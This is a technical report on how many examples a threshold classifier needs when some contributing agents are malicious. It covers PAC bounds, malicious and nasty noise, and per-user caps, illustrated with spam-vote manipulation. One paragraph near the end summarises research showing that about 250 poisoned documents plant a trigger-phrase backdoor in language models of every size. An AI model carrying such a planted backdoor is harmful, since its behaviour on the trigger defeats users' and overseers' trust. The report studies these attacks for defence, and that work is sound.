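# Learning a threshold classifier when some of the agents supplying the data are malicious: how many examples are needed

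## The threshold problem and the answer for clean data

A threshold classifier is a rule that labels an item positive when a number attached to it reaches a cut-off, and negative otherwise. For example, a mail provider might score every incoming message and file it as spam if the score is high enough. The provider does not know where to set the cut-off, so it learns from its users. Each time a user presses "spam" or "not spam", the provider gains one labelled score. If all the users are honest, the provider can work out how many of these examples it needs using computational learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much data and computing time learning takes.

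Some people who supply data are malicious. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, examined four months of votes at a large web mail provider and found spammers using bots to vote "not spam" on spam from accounts they had taken over. Their detection method flagged 1.1 million suspect accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, counted at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's filter in the same way between late November 2017 and early 2018. He also described the reverse attack, in which people report legitimate content as abusive to hurt a competitor or take revenge. One of his remedies was to limit the number of examples each user can contribute, which will be important later in this report. Other contributors simply want to do damage. The Poison Fountain project, which Landymore (2026) described in *Engineers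 Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, asks website owners to feed faulty code to AI companies' crawlers.

### What counts as learning

Each example consists of a real number x and a label, positive or negative. A threshold classifier with cut-off θ labels x positive when x ≥ θ. The learner has to find the true cut-off, θ*, or get close to it. *Introduction to the PAC Model* (Vaughan, 2011) gives height as an everyday case, where θ* is the height at which a person starts to count as tall.

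Leslie Valiant's 1984 framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning measures how close a learned cut-off θ̂ is to θ* by its error, the probability that the two label a new item differently. The framework assumes that the examples come independently from some probability distribution D, which the learner does not know, and that the new items come from the same D. For thresholds, the error is the probability that D puts between the two cut-offs. Distance along the line would be the wrong measure, because if hardly any messages score between 40 and 60, it hardly matters whether the cut-off is 40 or 60.

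*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) explains why the framework must let the learner fall short in two ways. Perfect accuracy could require the learner to see every rare case, so the learner is allowed an error of up to ε. Even a good method can draw a very unrepresentative sample, so the error may exceed ε with probability up to δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, for instance, the provider wants a filter that mislabels at most 1% of new messages, and wants its procedure to produce such a filter at least 95% of the time.

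*The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) defines sample complexity as the smallest number of examples n for which some learning algorithm has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every distribution D and every true classifier in the class. The algorithm is fixed before D and θ* are chosen, so it must work in the worst case and can't be tuned to a convenient distribution.

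### Exact labels: about 300 examples

Suppose first that the true threshold labels every example correctly, which learning theorists call the realizable case. A simple learner is enough here. It uses the smallest positive example as the cut-off, or labels everything negative if the sample has no positive examples.

Every positive example lies at or above θ*, so θ̂ does too, and the learner's only errors are the positive items from θ* up to θ̂, which it labels negative. If D puts no more than ε on everything from θ* upwards, the error cannot exceed ε. Otherwise, there is a smallest point u for which the stretch from θ* to u, including u, has mass at least ε. The part of that stretch strictly below u has mass at most ε. The two masses can differ if D puts positive probability on u itself.

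If even one example falls in the stretch, it is positive, so θ̂ ≤ u and the error is at most ε. The learner therefore fails only if all n examples miss the stretch. Each misses it with probability at most 1 − ε, and the examples are independent, so

probability of failure ≤ (1 − ε)^n ≤ e^(−εn).

The right-hand side is at most δ as soon as

n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε.

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is 2.996/0.01, which rounds up to 300 examples. (Using (1 − ε)^n directly gives 299.) Vaughan proves a slightly larger bound, ln(2/δ)/ε, or 369 examples, because her learner puts the cut-off midway between the largest negative example and the smallest positive one. That cut-off can land on either side of θ*, so her proof requires an example in a stretch on each side, and the factor of 2 accounts for the second stretch.

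The guarantee depends only on at least one of the 300 examples falling in the stretch just above θ*. On average three do, and removing the other 297 or so would not increase the learner's error.

No learner can manage with substantially fewer examples. Suppose a share q of all messages, slightly more than ε, have score 1 and the rest have score 0. Suppose also that θ* is either 1, so that a score of 1 means spam, or 2, so that nothing is spam. With probability (1 − q)^n, every example in the sample has score 0 and a negative label, and the sample is then identical in the two cases. A deterministic learner gives score 1 the same label in both, so in one of them its error is at least q, which exceeds ε. So (1 − q)^n must be at most δ, and letting q shrink towards ε gives the condition (1 − ε)^n ≤ δ. The smallest-positive rule succeeds under this same condition, so the sample complexity of thresholds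 for deterministic learners at these settings is exactly 299. A learner that guesses at random can be right half the time on the all-zero sample, which lowers the requirement from this construction to 230 examples but does not change its order of growth.

Hanneke quotes the lower bound as Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth published it in 1989, ((1 − ε)/ε) · ln(1/δ). This gives 297, a little below the exact count because the formula is simpler but slightly looser.

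Most theorems in this field cover classes of classifier far richer than thresholds, and their measure of richness is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labeling them positive or negative, some classifier in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Thresholds shatter any single point, since a cut-off at or below it makes it positive and a cut-off above it makes it negative. They shatter no pair, because if x₁ < x₂, no threshold can label x₁ positive and x₂ negative. So d = 1 for thresholds.

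For a general class with exact labels, the sample complexity is (d + log(1/δ))/ε up to a constant factor. The lower bound dates from 1989, but the upper bounds had an extra logarithmic factor until Hanneke removed it by using a majority vote among classifiers trained on overlapping parts of the data. When d = 1, the general bound matches, up to a constant factor, what the smallest-positive rule achieves by a much simpler method.

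### Noisy labels: tens of thousands

Exact labels are a strong assumption, because two honest users can label the same newsletter differently, and then no threshold fits both. In the noisy-label case, which the literature calls agnostic, D can be any distribution over pairs of x and label. Zero error may then be impossible, so the learner must instead keep its excess error (its own error minus that of the best threshold) to at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

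The number of examples needed then has a second factor of 1/ε. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) derive this in *Understanding Machine Learning* for a finite list of H candidate rules. For any one candidate, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent observations strays from its expected value, shows that the error rate on n examples differs from the true error rate by more than s with probability at most 2e^(−2ns²). Adding up this probability over all the candidates, with s = ε/2, shows that picking the candidate with the fewest mistakes on the sample succeeds when n ≥ 2 ln(2H/δ)/ε². If mail scores are whole numbers from 0 to 1,000, there are 1,002 different threshold rules, and the bound is about 212,000 examples.

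That formula can't be used directly for cut-offs on the real line, because there are infinitely many of them. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David get around this in their textbook by noting that a computer storing cut-offs in 64 bits can represent at most 2^64 of them, which gives about 961,000 examples. They acknowledge the drawback that the number of examples now depends on how the machine represents real numbers.

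For thresholds there is a way round it. Lay the negative examples out to the left of zero in order of x, and the positive ones to the right of zero, also in order. A cut-off θ is wrong about the negatives with x ≥ θ and the positives with x < θ, and in the new layout these always form a single interval around zero. Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1956 an inequality that covers the whole line at once (the sharp constant is Pascal Massart's, from 1990). Except with probability 2e^(−2ns²), the share of the sample lying to the left of any point is within s of the true share, for all points simultaneously. An interval has two ends, so every threshold's observed error rate is within 2s of its true one. Comparing the threshold that looks best with the one that is best doubles the gap again, to 4s. Setting 4s = ε gives

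n ≥ 8 ln(2/δ)/ε²,

or about 295,000 examples at the usual settings, however finely the scores are measured.

That constant is surely larger than necessary, but the 1/ε² growth is unavoidable. Suppose every message has the same score, and users call it spam with probability either 0.505 or 0.495. A threshold must label all the messages spam or none of them, and the wrong choice gives an excess error of 0.01. Choosing correctly amounts to telling which way a slightly biased coin leans. Even the best method, going with the majority, needs about 27,000 tosses to be right 95% of the time, compared with the 300 examples needed when labels were exact.

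*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) restates the classical result for general classes: order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples suffice for a class of VC dimension d, and for every d some classes need that many. It also reports a lower bound from 2014 for classes in which two classifiers can disagree on infinitely many points, as any two different thresholds on the real line do. Such classes need order log(1/δ)/ε² examples even if users never change their minds and every x has one fixed label, as long as the labels may follow a pattern that no classifier in the class fits. The clean benchmark for thresholds is therefore log(1/δ)/ε² with noisy labels and log(1/δ)/ε with exact ones.

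### Agents, some of them malicious

Now suppose the examples come from N agents, each sending at most b, so the total n is at most Nb. In Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, every agent sends exactly b examples, so n = Nb. Most agents are honest and send independent draws from D, with exact or noisy labels depending on the case. The other t agents are malicious.

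A malicious agent may send any numbers with any labels, up to the cap of b. Researchers usually assume the worst about what such an agent knows. Konstantinov and colleagues allow the adversary to see all the honest data and to know both the distribution and the learner's algorithm, while the learner does not know which agents to distrust. Malicious agents may also collude, as the hijacked mail accounts did under a single operator. Paid crowd workers could collude too, and *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) allows for workers who agree among themselves which of their assigned items to corrupt.

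The fraction of malicious agents, α = t/N, is easy to confuse with the fraction of corrupted examples, η, which can be as high as tb/n. The two are equal if every agent sends b examples, but that seldom happens. For example, if 10 of 1,000 agents are malicious and the cap is five examples each, the honest agents might send one example each while the malicious ones send five. Then 50 of the 1,040 examples are corrupted, so α is 1% and η is 4.8%.

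A pooled learner merges all the examples and ignores who sent them, so in the case just given it works with a single set of 1,040 scored messages. An agent-aware learner keeps track of who sent each example and can detect, for instance, that five odd examples came from one account. It can do anything a pooled learner can, because it can always ignore the senders.

It also matters when the adversary chooses its agents. Konstantinov and colleagues distinguish a fixed-set adversary, whose malicious agents are settled before any data is drawn, from a flexible-set adversary, who sees all the data before deciding which agents to take over. The flexible adversary is stronger because it can remove honest examples of its choosing. Suppose the learner uses the smallest-positive rule and 300 agents send one example each, with scores spread evenly along a range that extends well above θ*. Three of the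 agents are malicious, and they only send correctly labelled messages with very high scores, which are useless to the learner. If the three were fixed in advance, the learner has in effect 297 examples, and its chance of missing the error target ε = 0.01 rises from 4.9% to 5.1%. If the adversary picks them after seeing the data, it takes over agents whose examples fell in the stretch just above θ* where the learner needs an example. About 65% of the time there are three or fewer such agents, so the adversary can empty the stretch and make the learner fail.

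Work on corrupted single examples, without agents, makes the same division. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts malicious noise, where a coin toss for each example decides whether the adversary may replace it, with nasty noise, where the adversary sees the whole sample and chooses which examples to replace. Statisticians sometimes divide adversaries differently. In the "oblivious" model of *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023), the adversary must choose in advance both which samples to corrupt and their replacements, whereas a fixed-set adversary commits only to the agents and may still read everything before writing its examples.

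A general result narrows the gap. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that any algorithm that withstands an oblivious adversary can be made to withstand the corresponding one that sees the sample first, by collecting a larger sample and running the algorithm on a random part of it. If the original algorithm uses n examples, the larger sample needs on the order of n⁴, with further factors, and they show that a polynomial increase is unavoidable for some tasks. This may be acceptable if the only concern is whether learning is possible with a reasonable amount of data, but it is of little use when the exact number of examples matters, since 300 to the fourth power is about eight billion.

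A single malicious agent can break the clean rule with one example. The proof for exact labels relied on every positive example lying at or above θ*. The agent can violate this condition by taking a legitimate message with the lowest possible score and labeling it spam. The smallest positive example is then at the bottom of the scale, so the filter marks all mail as spam. If nine messages in ten are legitimate, the error is 0.9, no matter how many examples the honest users send.

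Reversing the rule does not help. A learner that puts the cut-off just above the largest negative example would be unaffected by that false "spam" report, but a single false "not spam" report on the highest-scoring message would ruin the result. Vaughan's midpoint rule is vulnerable to both kinds of false report. A malicious agent knows which rule the provider uses, so it can choose a report that will do damage.

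The question is how many examples n a learner needs, given t, b, ε and δ, to keep its error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the t malicious agents send. With noisy labels, the same requirement applies to its excess error. A second question is how far n exceeds the number needed without malicious agents, which is ln(1/δ)/ε, or log(1/δ)/ε² with noisy labels.

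## Corrupted examples before agents were modelled, 1985 to 2002

Valiant studied learning from corrupted data in 1985, a year after he introduced PAC learning. In his malicious noise model, which has no agents, the learner requests examples one at a time. On each request, an adversary supplies the example with fixed probability η, and otherwise it is drawn from D. The adversary may send any score with any label. It knows D, θ* and the learner's internal state, and it has unlimited computing power.

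In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, first presented in 1988, Kearns and Li had in mind fairly mundane sources of error, such as an occasionally faulty teacher or unreliable communication equipment. They assumed the errors could be as harmful as possible because broken equipment can corrupt data unpredictably. Valiant had suspected that learning under these conditions would be possible only at very low error rates, and Kearns and Li proved him right. If the malicious error rate η is at least ε/(1 + ε), no learner can guarantee an error below ε, however many examples it draws. For ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.99% of the examples.

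### Why more data cannot help

Kearns and Li's original proof does not cover thresholds. It lets the learner request either a positive or a negative example, and it requires two classifiers that each accept an item the other rejects. No two thresholds meet this requirement, because any score that reaches the higher cut-off also reaches the lower one. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a version in which all the examples come from one source. This version requires only two classifiers that agree on one item and disagree on another, which thresholds easily satisfy.

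The mail filter from the clean lower bound will do. A share ε of messages have score 1 and the rest have score 0. Either θ* = 1, so that a score of 1 means spam, or θ* = 2, so that nothing is spam. A filter that mislabels score 1 has error ε, which misses the target of an error strictly below ε. (If the target is "at most ε", a share slightly above ε gives the same result for every η above the limit.)

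Whenever the adversary gets a turn, it sends a message with score 1 and the wrong label. Each example the learner receives is then one of the following:

- score 0, labelled "not spam", with probability (1 − η)(1 − ε);
- score 1 with the correct label, with probability (1 − η)ε;
- score 1 with the wrong label, with probability η.

The two labels on score 1 are equally common when η = (1 − η)ε, that is, when η = ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01, a batch of 10,000 examples contains on average 9,802 messages with score 0, 99 with score 1 marked "spam" and 99 with score 1 marked "not spam". These averages are the same for θ* = 1 and θ* = 2, and so is the distribution of the learner's output. If the learner labels score 1 correctly with probability 0.7 when θ* = 1, it labels score 1 wrongly with probability 0.7 when θ* = 2. It therefore fails at least half the time for at least one of the two cut-offs.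 The same is true for any larger η, because the adversary can send honest examples on its extra turns.

With noisy labels, the correct label was still slightly more likely than the wrong one, so the learner could identify it given enough examples. Here the adversary makes the two labels equally likely, so no number of examples is enough to tell which is correct.

The theorem also means that if a share η of the examples is malicious, no learner can guarantee an error below η/(1 − η). With 5% malicious examples, this limit is about 5.3%.

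### How many examples are enough below the limit

A learner can get arbitrarily close to the floor by picking the cut-off that the fewest examples contradict, which is called minimum disagreement or empirical risk minimisation. A single false report can ruin the smallest-positive rule, but here it changes each cut-off's count of contradictions by at most one. The learner does not need to know η.

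For thresholds, the proof works by counting the examples that a cut-off contradicts. Let K be the number of corrupted examples. The true cut-off θ* contradicts no honest examples, so it contradicts at most K in all. A cut-off θ above θ* with error greater than ε contradicts every honest example between θ* and θ. These include all the honest examples in the stretch of mass ε just above θ*, which the clean proof also used. Let X be the number of honest examples in that stretch. Even if every corrupted example agrees with θ and contradicts θ*, the learner can choose θ only if X ≤ K.

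Each new example adds one to X with probability at least (1 − η)ε, and one to K with probability η. So X grows faster than K on average whenever η is below ε/(1 + ε). The same argument applies to cut-offs below θ*, so the learner's probability of failure is at most twice the probability that X ≤ K.

The gap between the two rates determines how many examples this takes. After n examples, X leads by about nΔ on average, where Δ = ε/(1 + ε) − η is the distance of η from the limit. Chance moves the difference by roughly √(2εn), so the lead outgrows the fluctuations once n is of order ε/Δ².

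The adversary's strategy in the previous proof shows that no learner can do much better. Against this strategy, the learner's best option is to follow the majority of the labels on score 1, and it fails if the wrong labels outnumber the right ones. The table gives approximate numbers from the two calculations for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

| Malicious share η | Every learner needs at least | Minimum disagreement needs at most |
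|---|---|---|
| 0 | 230 | 368 |
| 0.5% | 1,600 | 2,500 |
| 0.9% | 62,000 | 89,000 |
| 0.98% | 5.1 million | 7.3 million |
| 0.991% or more | impossible | impossible |

The first row has 230 instead of 299 because the learner in that row may guess when it has seen no message with score 1. A provider that faces half a percent of malicious examples can compensate by collecting several times as much data. At 0.98%, it could not realistically collect enough, although compensating is still possible under the theorem.

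*Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* gives the first nontrivial lower bound for malicious noise. Any class of VC dimension d needs at least order ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples. For thresholds d = 1, and since Δ is smaller than ε, the 1/Δ term is smaller than ε/Δ² and can be dropped. Without malicious examples, ε/Δ² is about 1/ε, the clean rate. It is four times as large when the malicious fraction is half its limit, and a hundred times as large at nine-tenths of the limit.

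For rich classes, minimum disagreement can use more examples than necessary. Close to the limit it needs at least order dε/Δ² examples. For one such class, all subsets of d elements, a better algorithm needs only about ε/Δ² + d/Δ, up to logarithmic factors. This advantage disappears when d = 1, so a better algorithm could reduce the number of examples needed to learn a threshold by at most a constant factor.

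### An adversary that can change only labels

The impossibility proof relied on the adversary being free to send a score of 1 whenever it had a turn. Diochnos uses the term malicious classification noise for the case where the adversary must keep the message that D produced and can change only the label. This is far easier to withstand than full malicious noise, where an η of 1% was already too much. The adversary gets a turn on only a share η of the messages with score 1, so most labels on that score stay correct for any η below one half. Even if η is 20%, seven messages with score 1 give the correct majority 97% of the time, and 700 examples contain seven such messages on average.

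Diochnos presents a sample-size bound for the case where each label flips at random with probability η, which Dana Angluin and Philip Laird first studied in 1988. A rule with true error e disagrees with the flipped labels at a rate of η + e(1 − 2η). The flips therefore leave the ranking of the rules unchanged but shrink the differences between them by a factor of 1 − 2η. For a list of H candidate rules, minimum disagreement succeeds with

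n ≥ 2 ln(2H/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²).

For the 1,002 threshold rules on whole-number scores from 0 to 1,000, flipping 20% of the labels raises the bound from 212,000 examples to 589,000. Both figures are far higher than thresholds seem to need, judging by the 700 examples above. Diochnos also shows that an adversary who can decide at each turn whether to flip the label makes the statistical problem no harder than random flips do.

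This helps somewhat when a provider's honest users are careless. It helps much less against malicious users, because they can choose which messages to report on. The spammers who voted "not spam" from hijacked accounts, for example, voted on their own spam rather than on random messages.

### Nasty noise

In 2002, Nader Bshouty, Nadav Eiron and Eyal Kushilevitz introduced nasty noise, in which the adversary sees the whole sample before choosing which examples to replace. The number it may replace has the same distribution as under malicious noise, with an average of ηn, so its only new power is choosing which ones.

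That choice roughly doubles the damage. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz proved that no learner that outputs a fixed classifier can guarantee an error below 2η. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) explains the argument, which applies directly to the two mail filters. Suppose a share 2η of the messages have score 1. The adversary tosses a fair coin for each of them and reverses the label if it lands heads. On average it alters a share η of the whole sample, the most it is allowed. Half the messages with score 1 now carry each label, whether θ* is 1 or 2. The filter must give every message with score 1 the same label, and for one of the two cut-offs that label is wrong for all of them.

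The two floors differ because an adversary can target honest reports under nasty noise but not under malicious noise. Under malicious noise, the adversary can add false reports on score 1 but cannot target the honest ones already there. Under nasty noise, it can turn an honest report into a false one, which moves the tally by two. A provider that wants an error of 1% can therefore tolerate just under 0.5% nasty noise, compared with 0.99% malicious noise.

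Minimum disagreement can also get arbitrarily close to this floor. The cut-off it picks contradicts at most K examples in the corrupted sample, where K is again the number of corrupted examples. It therefore contradicts at most 2K examples in the original sample, since only K were changed. So the learner succeeds if more than 2K of the original examples lie in the stretch of mass ε on each side of θ*. For fixed δ, this takes on the order of ε/(ε − 2η)² examples. At ε = 1% and η = 0.45%, nasty noise raises the number of examples needed to about a hundred times the clean rate, compared with only three or four times under malicious noise.

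Blanc and colleagues found in 2025 that nasty noise is essentially no harder than malicious noise for polynomial-time learners that have to work with every distribution D. Any such learner with error ε under malicious noise can be converted into one with error at most 1.01(ε(1 − η) + η) under nasty noise. When ε is the best possible malicious error, η/(1 − η), this bound equals 1.01 · 2η, so the conversion adds almost no error beyond the known lower bounds.

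The opposite holds for learners built for one known distribution. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, fast learners for some classes can tolerate a hundred times, or any other multiple, as much malicious noise as nasty noise.

Neither theorem changes the numbers for thresholds, because the best cut-off was already quick to find. A computer sorts the n examples by score, tries the n + 1 places where a cut-off could go, and picks the one with the fewest disagreements. The classes that separate the two kinds of noise are artificial ones built from pseudorandom functions.

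One part of the work by Blanc and colleagues fits threshold learning fairly well. They define algorithms that ignore contradictory examples, whose output stays the same if someone adds the same item twice with opposite labels. If such an algorithm withstands malicious noise at rate η on a known distribution, an efficient learner can withstand nasty noise at any rate below η/2 on the same distribution. Minimum disagreement with a fixed way of breaking ties has this property, since a contradictory pair adds exactly one mistake to every cut-off. The smallest-positive rule lacks it, because a contradictory pair at the lowest possible score moves its cut-off down to that score.

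### Filters that toss a coin

Both floors depend on the filter having to give every message with score 1 the same label. If it instead marks each of these messages as spam with probability one half, it is wrong about half of them on average, whichever cut-off is the true one. This halves the error in the two-filter examples, from η/(1 − η) to η/(2(1 − η)) under malicious noise and from 2η to η under nasty noise.

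Researchers have known since 1999 that randomising the learner helps. As Blanc recounts, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that no randomised learner can get its error below ½ · η/(1 − η) under malicious noise. They could approach that value only with a sample larger than the number of possible items, which is impossible when scores are real numbers. With a reasonable sample, they reached 6/7 of the lowest error possible for a deterministic learner. In 2026 Blanc closed the gap with a learner whose error is at most ½ · η/(1 − η) + γ, using order d/γ² examples, or order 1/γ² for thresholds with δ fixed. If the factor of ½ is relaxed to 0.51, order 1/γ examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors.

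Blanc's learner outputs a random mixture of majority votes, each among seven classifiers from the class. For thresholds, each majority vote is itself a threshold, because at least four of seven cut-offs accept a score exactly when it reaches the fourth-lowest cut-off. The provider can therefore draw a cut-off at random for each message from a distribution that the learner has worked out. Blanc shows that for some classes of VC dimension 1, mixing classifiers from the class cannot achieve the optimal error. His example is a class in which every classifier accepts exactly one item. This difficulty does not arise for thresholds under malicious noise.

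Under nasty noise, the same learner achieves an error close to 3η/2. Blanc proves that this is the best possible for classes with large VC dimension d, but his lower bound requires d to be at least 4 and weakens by a term of order 1/d, so it does not cover thresholds. The two-filter example still rules out an error below η. These results therefore place the best error of a randomised learner for thresholds between η and 3η/2.

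Another of Blanc's results does apply to thresholds, because the two classifiers in its proof are the two mail filters. Suppose 3% of all examples have score 1, and two-thirds of those are labelled "spam". Score 1 may really mean spam, with a malicious adversary supplying the "not spam" reports, which make up 1% of the sample. Or nothing may be spam, and an adversary who can change only labels has falsified 2% of all labels. The filter must mark score 1 as spam at least three-quarters of the time to achieve the optimal error for malicious noise, but at most two-thirds of the time to achieve the optimal error for corrupted labels, which is η with randomisation. No learner can achieve both, so the provider has to decide which attack it is more worried about. This conflict doesn't arise for learners that output fixed classifiers, since minimum disagreement is then optimal in both settings, though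 the error floors are higher.

Flipping a coin helps most when many messages share exactly the same score. Suppose the disputed messages instead had scores spread evenly between 1 and 2. A fixed cut-off of 1.5 would then be wrong about half of them for either value of θ*. Blanc proves more generally that if no single item carries much probability, a randomised classifier can be turned into a fixed one with about the same error, although the fixed one need not be a threshold. The lower bounds on error for deterministic classifiers therefore matter most to a provider with coarse scores, such as whole numbers from 0 to 10.

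### A fixed share of bad examples

In all of these models, η is fixed in advance and stays constant as the sample grows. Doubling the sample therefore doubles the expected number of corrupted examples, which is why floors such as η/(1 − η) and 2η remain however much data the learner collects. The assumption suits the unreliable equipment that Kearns and Li described, which might garble a steady share of the data passing through it. Diochnos separates such noise from poisoning attacks, in which the adversary has a budget set in advance and chooses where to use it. Malicious agents under a cap fit poisoning better, since t of them can send at most tb examples in total, however many honest users the provider recruits.

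## Pooled data with a cap on each agent's examples

The pool contains at most tb bad examples, so the corrupted share η is at most tb/n, which shrinks as honest users send more. A provider can therefore reach any accuracy by collecting enough data, which was impossible when η was fixed.

With exact labels, a pooled learner needs on the order of (tb + log(1/δ))/ε examples, and that many are enough. Both bounds have short proofs. The running example has t = 5 malicious agents and a cap of b = 20 examples per agent, which gives 100 bad examples. As before, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

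### Skipping the lowest spam reports

A learner that knows tb can protect the smallest-positive rule from false "spam" reports by skipping the tb lowest-scoring positive examples and using the next-lowest score as its cut-off. If there are tb or fewer positive examples, it labels everything negative.

Honest positive examples never lie below θ*, so any positive example below θ* came from a malicious agent. There are at most tb such examples, and the learner skips the tb lowest positive examples, so its cut-off cannot be below θ*.

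The cut-off could still be too high. As in the clean proof, let u be the smallest point for which the stretch from θ* to u has mass at least ε. If at least tb + 1 honest examples fall in that stretch, at least tb + 1 positive examples lie at or below u, so the cut-off is no higher than u and the error is at most ε. Malicious agents cannot prevent this, because extra positive examples can only lower the cut-off and the rule ignores negative ones.

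So the learner fails only if tb or fewer honest examples land in the stretch. With m honest examples, the expected number is at least εm. A standard tail bound, which Kearns and Li also use, puts the chance that a count with mean μ comes out at (1 − γ)μ or lower at no more than e^(−γ²μ/2). Setting (1 − γ)μ equal to tb and solving for m, with L = ln(1/δ), gives

m ≥ (tb + L + √(2tbL + L²))/ε.

The square root is never larger than tb + L, so 2(tb + ln(1/δ))/ε honest examples always suffice.

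In the running example, the longer formula gives about 12,800 honest examples. The tail bound is slightly loose, and computing the binomial probability directly gives about 11,800, roughly 40 times the 299 needed with clean data. With a single malicious agent and the same cap, the requirement is about 2,900.

Malicious agents do the most harm to this rule by sending nothing. If they send 100 false "spam" reports for the lowest score, the learner skips exactly those and uses the smallest honest positive example, so its average error is under 0.01%. If they send nothing, the learner discards 100 honest examples instead, and its average error is about 0.86%.

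Minimum disagreement avoids this waste. By the counting argument from the malicious noise model, it succeeds if more than tb honest examples fall in the stretch of mass ε on each side of θ*. Meeting this condition on both sides takes about 12,150 honest examples, only 3% more. When the malicious agents submit no examples, the rule fits the honest data. It doesn't need tb as an input, but the provider still needs an estimate of tb to tell when it has collected enough examples.

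These figures assume a fixed-set adversary. A flexible-set adversary, which chooses its agents after seeing the data, can also remove up to tb honest examples. The stretch must then start with more than 2tb honest examples, which requires about 22,500 examples in total.

That figure is pessimistic if every agent holds 20 independent draws. Very few agents will have more than two examples in a stretch containing 1% of the mass. An adversary who takes over the five agents with the most examples there removes only ten or eleven useful examples, so around 13,000 examples are enough.

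### Why a pooled learner needs this many

The lower bound uses the same two mail filters as the malicious noise limit, with θ* = 1 or θ* = 2. A fraction q of the messages, slightly more than ε, have score 1, and the rest have score 0.

Suppose Y of the m honest examples have score 1. If Y is at most tb, the malicious agents send only Y examples, all with score 1 and the opposite label. The pool then contains Y messages with score 1 marked "spam", Y with score 1 marked "not spam", and m − Y with score 0. This pool is the same for both values of θ*, so the learner's filter has an error of q for one of them, whichever label it gives to score 1.

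The learner's failure probabilities for the two cut-offs therefore add up to at least the probability that Y ≤ tb. At least one of them is half that or more. To keep both at δ or below, the learner needs

P(Y ≤ tb) ≤ 2δ.

In the running example, this requirement approaches about 11,400 honest examples as q shrinks towards ε. The skipping rule needs 11,800, so no pooled learner that outputs a fixed filter can improve on it by more than about 4%.

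The general bound follows from the same condition. If qm is at most tb, then Y is at most tb with probability at least one half, and the learner fails with probability at least one quarter for one of the cut-offs. So for any δ below one quarter, m must be at least tb/ε. Malicious agents can also behave honestly, so the requirement for clean data, of order log(1/δ)/ε, still applies. Together, the two requirements give a lower bound of order (tb + log(1/δ))/ε.

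As a check, the Kearns–Li limit requires η to be below ε/(1 + ε). With η = tb/n, this becomes

n > tb(1 + ε)/ε,

or more than 10,100 examples in total, of which 10,000 are honest. The other 1,800 honest examples are a margin for bad luck, since the number that fall in the stretch varies from sample to sample. With 11,800 honest examples and 100 bad ones, η is 0.84%, safely under the limit of 0.99%.

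Each extra bad example requires about 1/ε more honest ones to keep the error at ε, or about 100 more when ε = 0.01. A fixed number of bad examples matters less as the honest data grow. With 100 bad examples and 118,000 honest ones, the provider can guarantee an error of at most 0.1%.

Large language models can behave very differently. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents meant to teach them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

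The difference probably arises because clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so adding more of it provides almost no evidence against what the poisoned examples teach. In the threshold problem, a larger sample contains more honest messages near θ*, and these eventually outnumber the false reports. The threshold guarantee also measures error only on items drawn from D, so it doesn't count errors on a trigger that never occurs naturally. Souly and colleagues did find that further training on clean data slowly weakened a related attack, in which the trigger made the model switch from English to German.

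### Choosing the cap

Lowering the cap b reduces the requirement, which grows with tb, but it also limits how many examples each honest agent can send. If every agent sends exactly b examples, b appears on both sides of the requirement and nearly cancels. With five malicious agents and ε = 0.01, the provider needs about 1,050 honest agents at a cap of one example, 590 at a cap of 20 and 538 at a cap of 100. The number stays above 500 however high the cap, because at 500 the malicious agents would supply too large a share of the pool. Only a learner that uses the record of which agent sent each example can manage with fewer.

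Real contributors rarely send equal amounts of data. *The YLI-MED Corpus* (2015) describes a collection of videos for research on recognising events, including an alternative training set that deliberately keeps this imbalance. In that set, 48 users contributed the 211 videos of people attempting board tricks. The average was 4.4 videos per user, but one user supplied 63, and the top ten supplied 78.7% of the total.

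If these were labelled scores and the most prolific user were malicious, 30% of the data would be bad, and no pooled learner could guarantee an error below about 43%. A cap of one example per user would discard more than three-quarters of the videos, but it would leave 47 honest examples and only one bad one. A learner that skipped the lowest positive example could then guarantee an error just under 10% at δ = 0.05.

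In general, let honest agent i hold n_i examples. Under a cap of b, the provider keeps min(n_i, b) of them, so it needs

Σ min(n_i, b) ≥ C(tb + ln(1/δ))/ε,

where the sum covers the honest agents. The constant C = 2 is always enough, by the proof above. Dividing by b gives

Σ min(n_i/b, 1) ≥ C(t + ln(1/δ)/b)/ε.

The left-hand side is the number of honest agents, where an agent with fewer examples than the cap counts as a fraction, its number of examples divided by the cap. An agent with five examples counts fully under a cap of five but as a quarter under a cap of 20. Raising the cap lowers the left-hand side once some honest agents have fewer examples than the cap. It also lowers the right-hand side, but never below Ct/ε.

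Suppose a provider has 900 honest users and five malicious accounts. Of the honest users, 200 hold five examples each, 600 hold 25 and 100 hold 500. Each malicious account sends as many examples as the cap allows. The table uses the direct binomial calculation instead of C = 2. Its last column gives the error that the skipping rule can guarantee with the honest examples kept.

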